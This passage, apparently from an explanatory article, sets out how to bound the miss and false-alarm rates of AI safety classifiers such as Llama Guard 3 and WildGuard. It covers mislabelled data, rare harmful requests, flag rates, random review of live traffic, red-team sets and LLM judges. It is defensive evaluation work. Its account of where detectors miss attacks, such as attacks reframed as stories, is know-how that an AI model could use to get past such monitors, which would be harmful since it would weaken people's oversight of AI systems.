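| The two wrong labels | What the team sees | Stated bound on the miss rate | Bound with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts labelled harmful, which the detector passes | 2 misses in 50 | 12.1% | 6.1% |
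| Harmless prompts labelled harmful, which the detector flags | No misses in 50 | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| Harmful prompts labelled harmless, which the detector misses | No misses in 50 | 5.8% | 11.6% |

The first kind of mistake makes a good detector look worse than it is. The third is more dangerous because it hides real misses. It may well also be the most likely of the three, because a harmful request that looks harmless to the person labelling it may look harmless to the detector too.

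Rechecking labels can make the bound too low if the team rechecks only the detector's misses. Suppose the detector misses two of 50 harmful prompts, and the team wrongly relabels both as harmless. The bound on the miss rate drops from 12.1% to 6.1%, although the detector is no better. To avoid this, a second person should recheck all the labels, harmful and harmless, without seeing the detector's outputs.

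### When one request in 1,000 is harmful

A detector with good error rates can still be wrong in most of its alarms. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, then

share of alarms that are right = h × catch rate / (h × catch rate + (1 − h) × false-alarm rate).

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 95% of harmful requests with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 requests, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%.

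Only 1.3% of Llama Guard 3's alarms would be correct at the error rates from Hu's audit. That figure is probably too low for ordinary traffic, because benchmarks include harmless prompts written to look suspicious. The Gemini probe's false-alarm rate was almost ten times as high on harmless cybersecurity questions as on ordinary prompts.

Rarity also affects which detector a team should prefer. Hu compares detectors by their expected cost per request,

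cost = (1 − h) × false-alarm rate + h × λ × miss rate,

where λ is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. On a balanced test set, WildGuard costs less than Llama Guard 3 as soon as λ is above about 0.35. When one request in 1,000 is harmful, λ has to be above about 350. For ordinary rude messages that might be too much to ask, but for help with a biological weapon it seems far too low.

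Unless the penalty for misses is large, the formula can give the lowest cost to a detector that hardly works. Hu found that, among the general-purpose models, OLMo 2 had the lowest cost when at most 5% of content was harmful, although it missed 54% of harmful items.

### Why false alarms are cheaper to bound

The held-out formula is the same for both errors, so certifying that either rate is at most 5% takes 59 error-free cases, which must be harmless for the false-alarm rate and harmful for the miss rate. But if a fraction h of requests is harmful, finding n harmless cases by random review takes about n/(1 − h) reviews, and finding n harmful ones takes about n/h. When one request in 1,000 is harmful, that is about 60 reviews for the false-alarm rate and 59,000 for the miss rate. At a minute each, the 59,000 reviews would take about 980 hours.

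The same imbalance appears in the Gemini tests, which used 33,132 ordinary prompts but only 431 attacks rewritten as stories. If the prompts were independent draws, the held-out bounds would be less than 0.1 percentage points above the observed false-alarm rate and about four points above the observed miss rate.

A developer can even limit the false-alarm rate without labelling anything. False alarms can't outnumber alarms, so

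false-alarm rate ≤ share of requests flagged / (1 − h).

Anthropic's final system flagged 0.05% of requests during a month of live traffic. Even if every flag was a mistake, the false-alarm rate was about 0.05%, provided harmful requests were rare. This is much lower than the 2025 figure in *Constitutional Classifiers*, where the detectors raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations.

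A low flag rate is no evidence of a low miss rate, since a detector that passes everything has a flag rate of zero. It can even imply a high miss rate. If a system should block 0.1% of requests but flags only 0.05%, it misses at least half of the requests it should block. Requests for help with weapons of mass destruction are presumably much rarer than 0.1%, but nobody can work out the miss rate from the flag rate without knowing how rare they are.

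### Random review of live traffic

To learn about misses in live traffic, someone has to read requests that the detector passed. Suppose a detector flags about 11,000 of a million requests, and the team checks the flagged requests and finds that 950 are harmful. The team then reads a random sample of 3,000 passed requests and finds nothing harmful. At δ = 5%, at most 0.1% of the passed requests are harmful. That allows nearly 1,000 misses, so the upper bound on the miss rate is about 51%.

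A red-team set gives a much lower figure. If the detector caught all 60 of the team's harmful prompts, the held-out bound is 4.9%, which would mean at most 49 misses alongside the 950 catches. But this holds only if live attackers send the same kinds of requests as the red-teamers. The random review doesn't depend on that assumption because the team drew its sample from live traffic.

The review can also test whether the red-team bound applies to live traffic. If there were only 49 misses among the passed requests, a random sample of 3,000 would include two or more of them about 1% of the time. Finding two would therefore be strong evidence that the bound does not apply. The team might also find in those two requests a kind of attack that none of its red-teamers had tried.

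This check depends on careful labelling. A reviewer who wrongly marks one harmless request in 1,000 as harmful would report about three harmful requests in a sample of 3,000, even if the detector had missed nothing. A second person should therefore check every request marked harmful. Harmful requests wrongly marked harmless are harder to correct, because nobody will recheck the thousands of requests marked harmless.

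Some services can't run such a review because contracts or privacy policies stop staff from reading what users write. For them, *CorrectGuard* proposes that a language model judge the detector's decisions instead. In its tests, GPT-5.4 was given ten labelled examples from other datasets and then judged decisions on a new dataset. Depending on the detector and prompting method, it found 57% to 73% of the wrong decisions, and 54% to 75% of the decisions it called wrong were wrong. These verdicts could help a team decide where to look for errors, but they are too unreliable to replace human labels in an error bound.

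For cases where stricter rules forbid even automated systems from reading the text, *CorrectGuard* also tested a small classifier that received only scrambled numerical representations of the inputs. Its accuracy ranged from 0.5 percentage points worse to 3.1 points better than assuming the detector was always right.

Keeping traffic for a limited time makes later review possible, but it can also limit outside evaluation. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, everyone who uses Claude Fable 5 must let Anthropic keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. Some outside evaluators withheld their private test prompts because of this rule.
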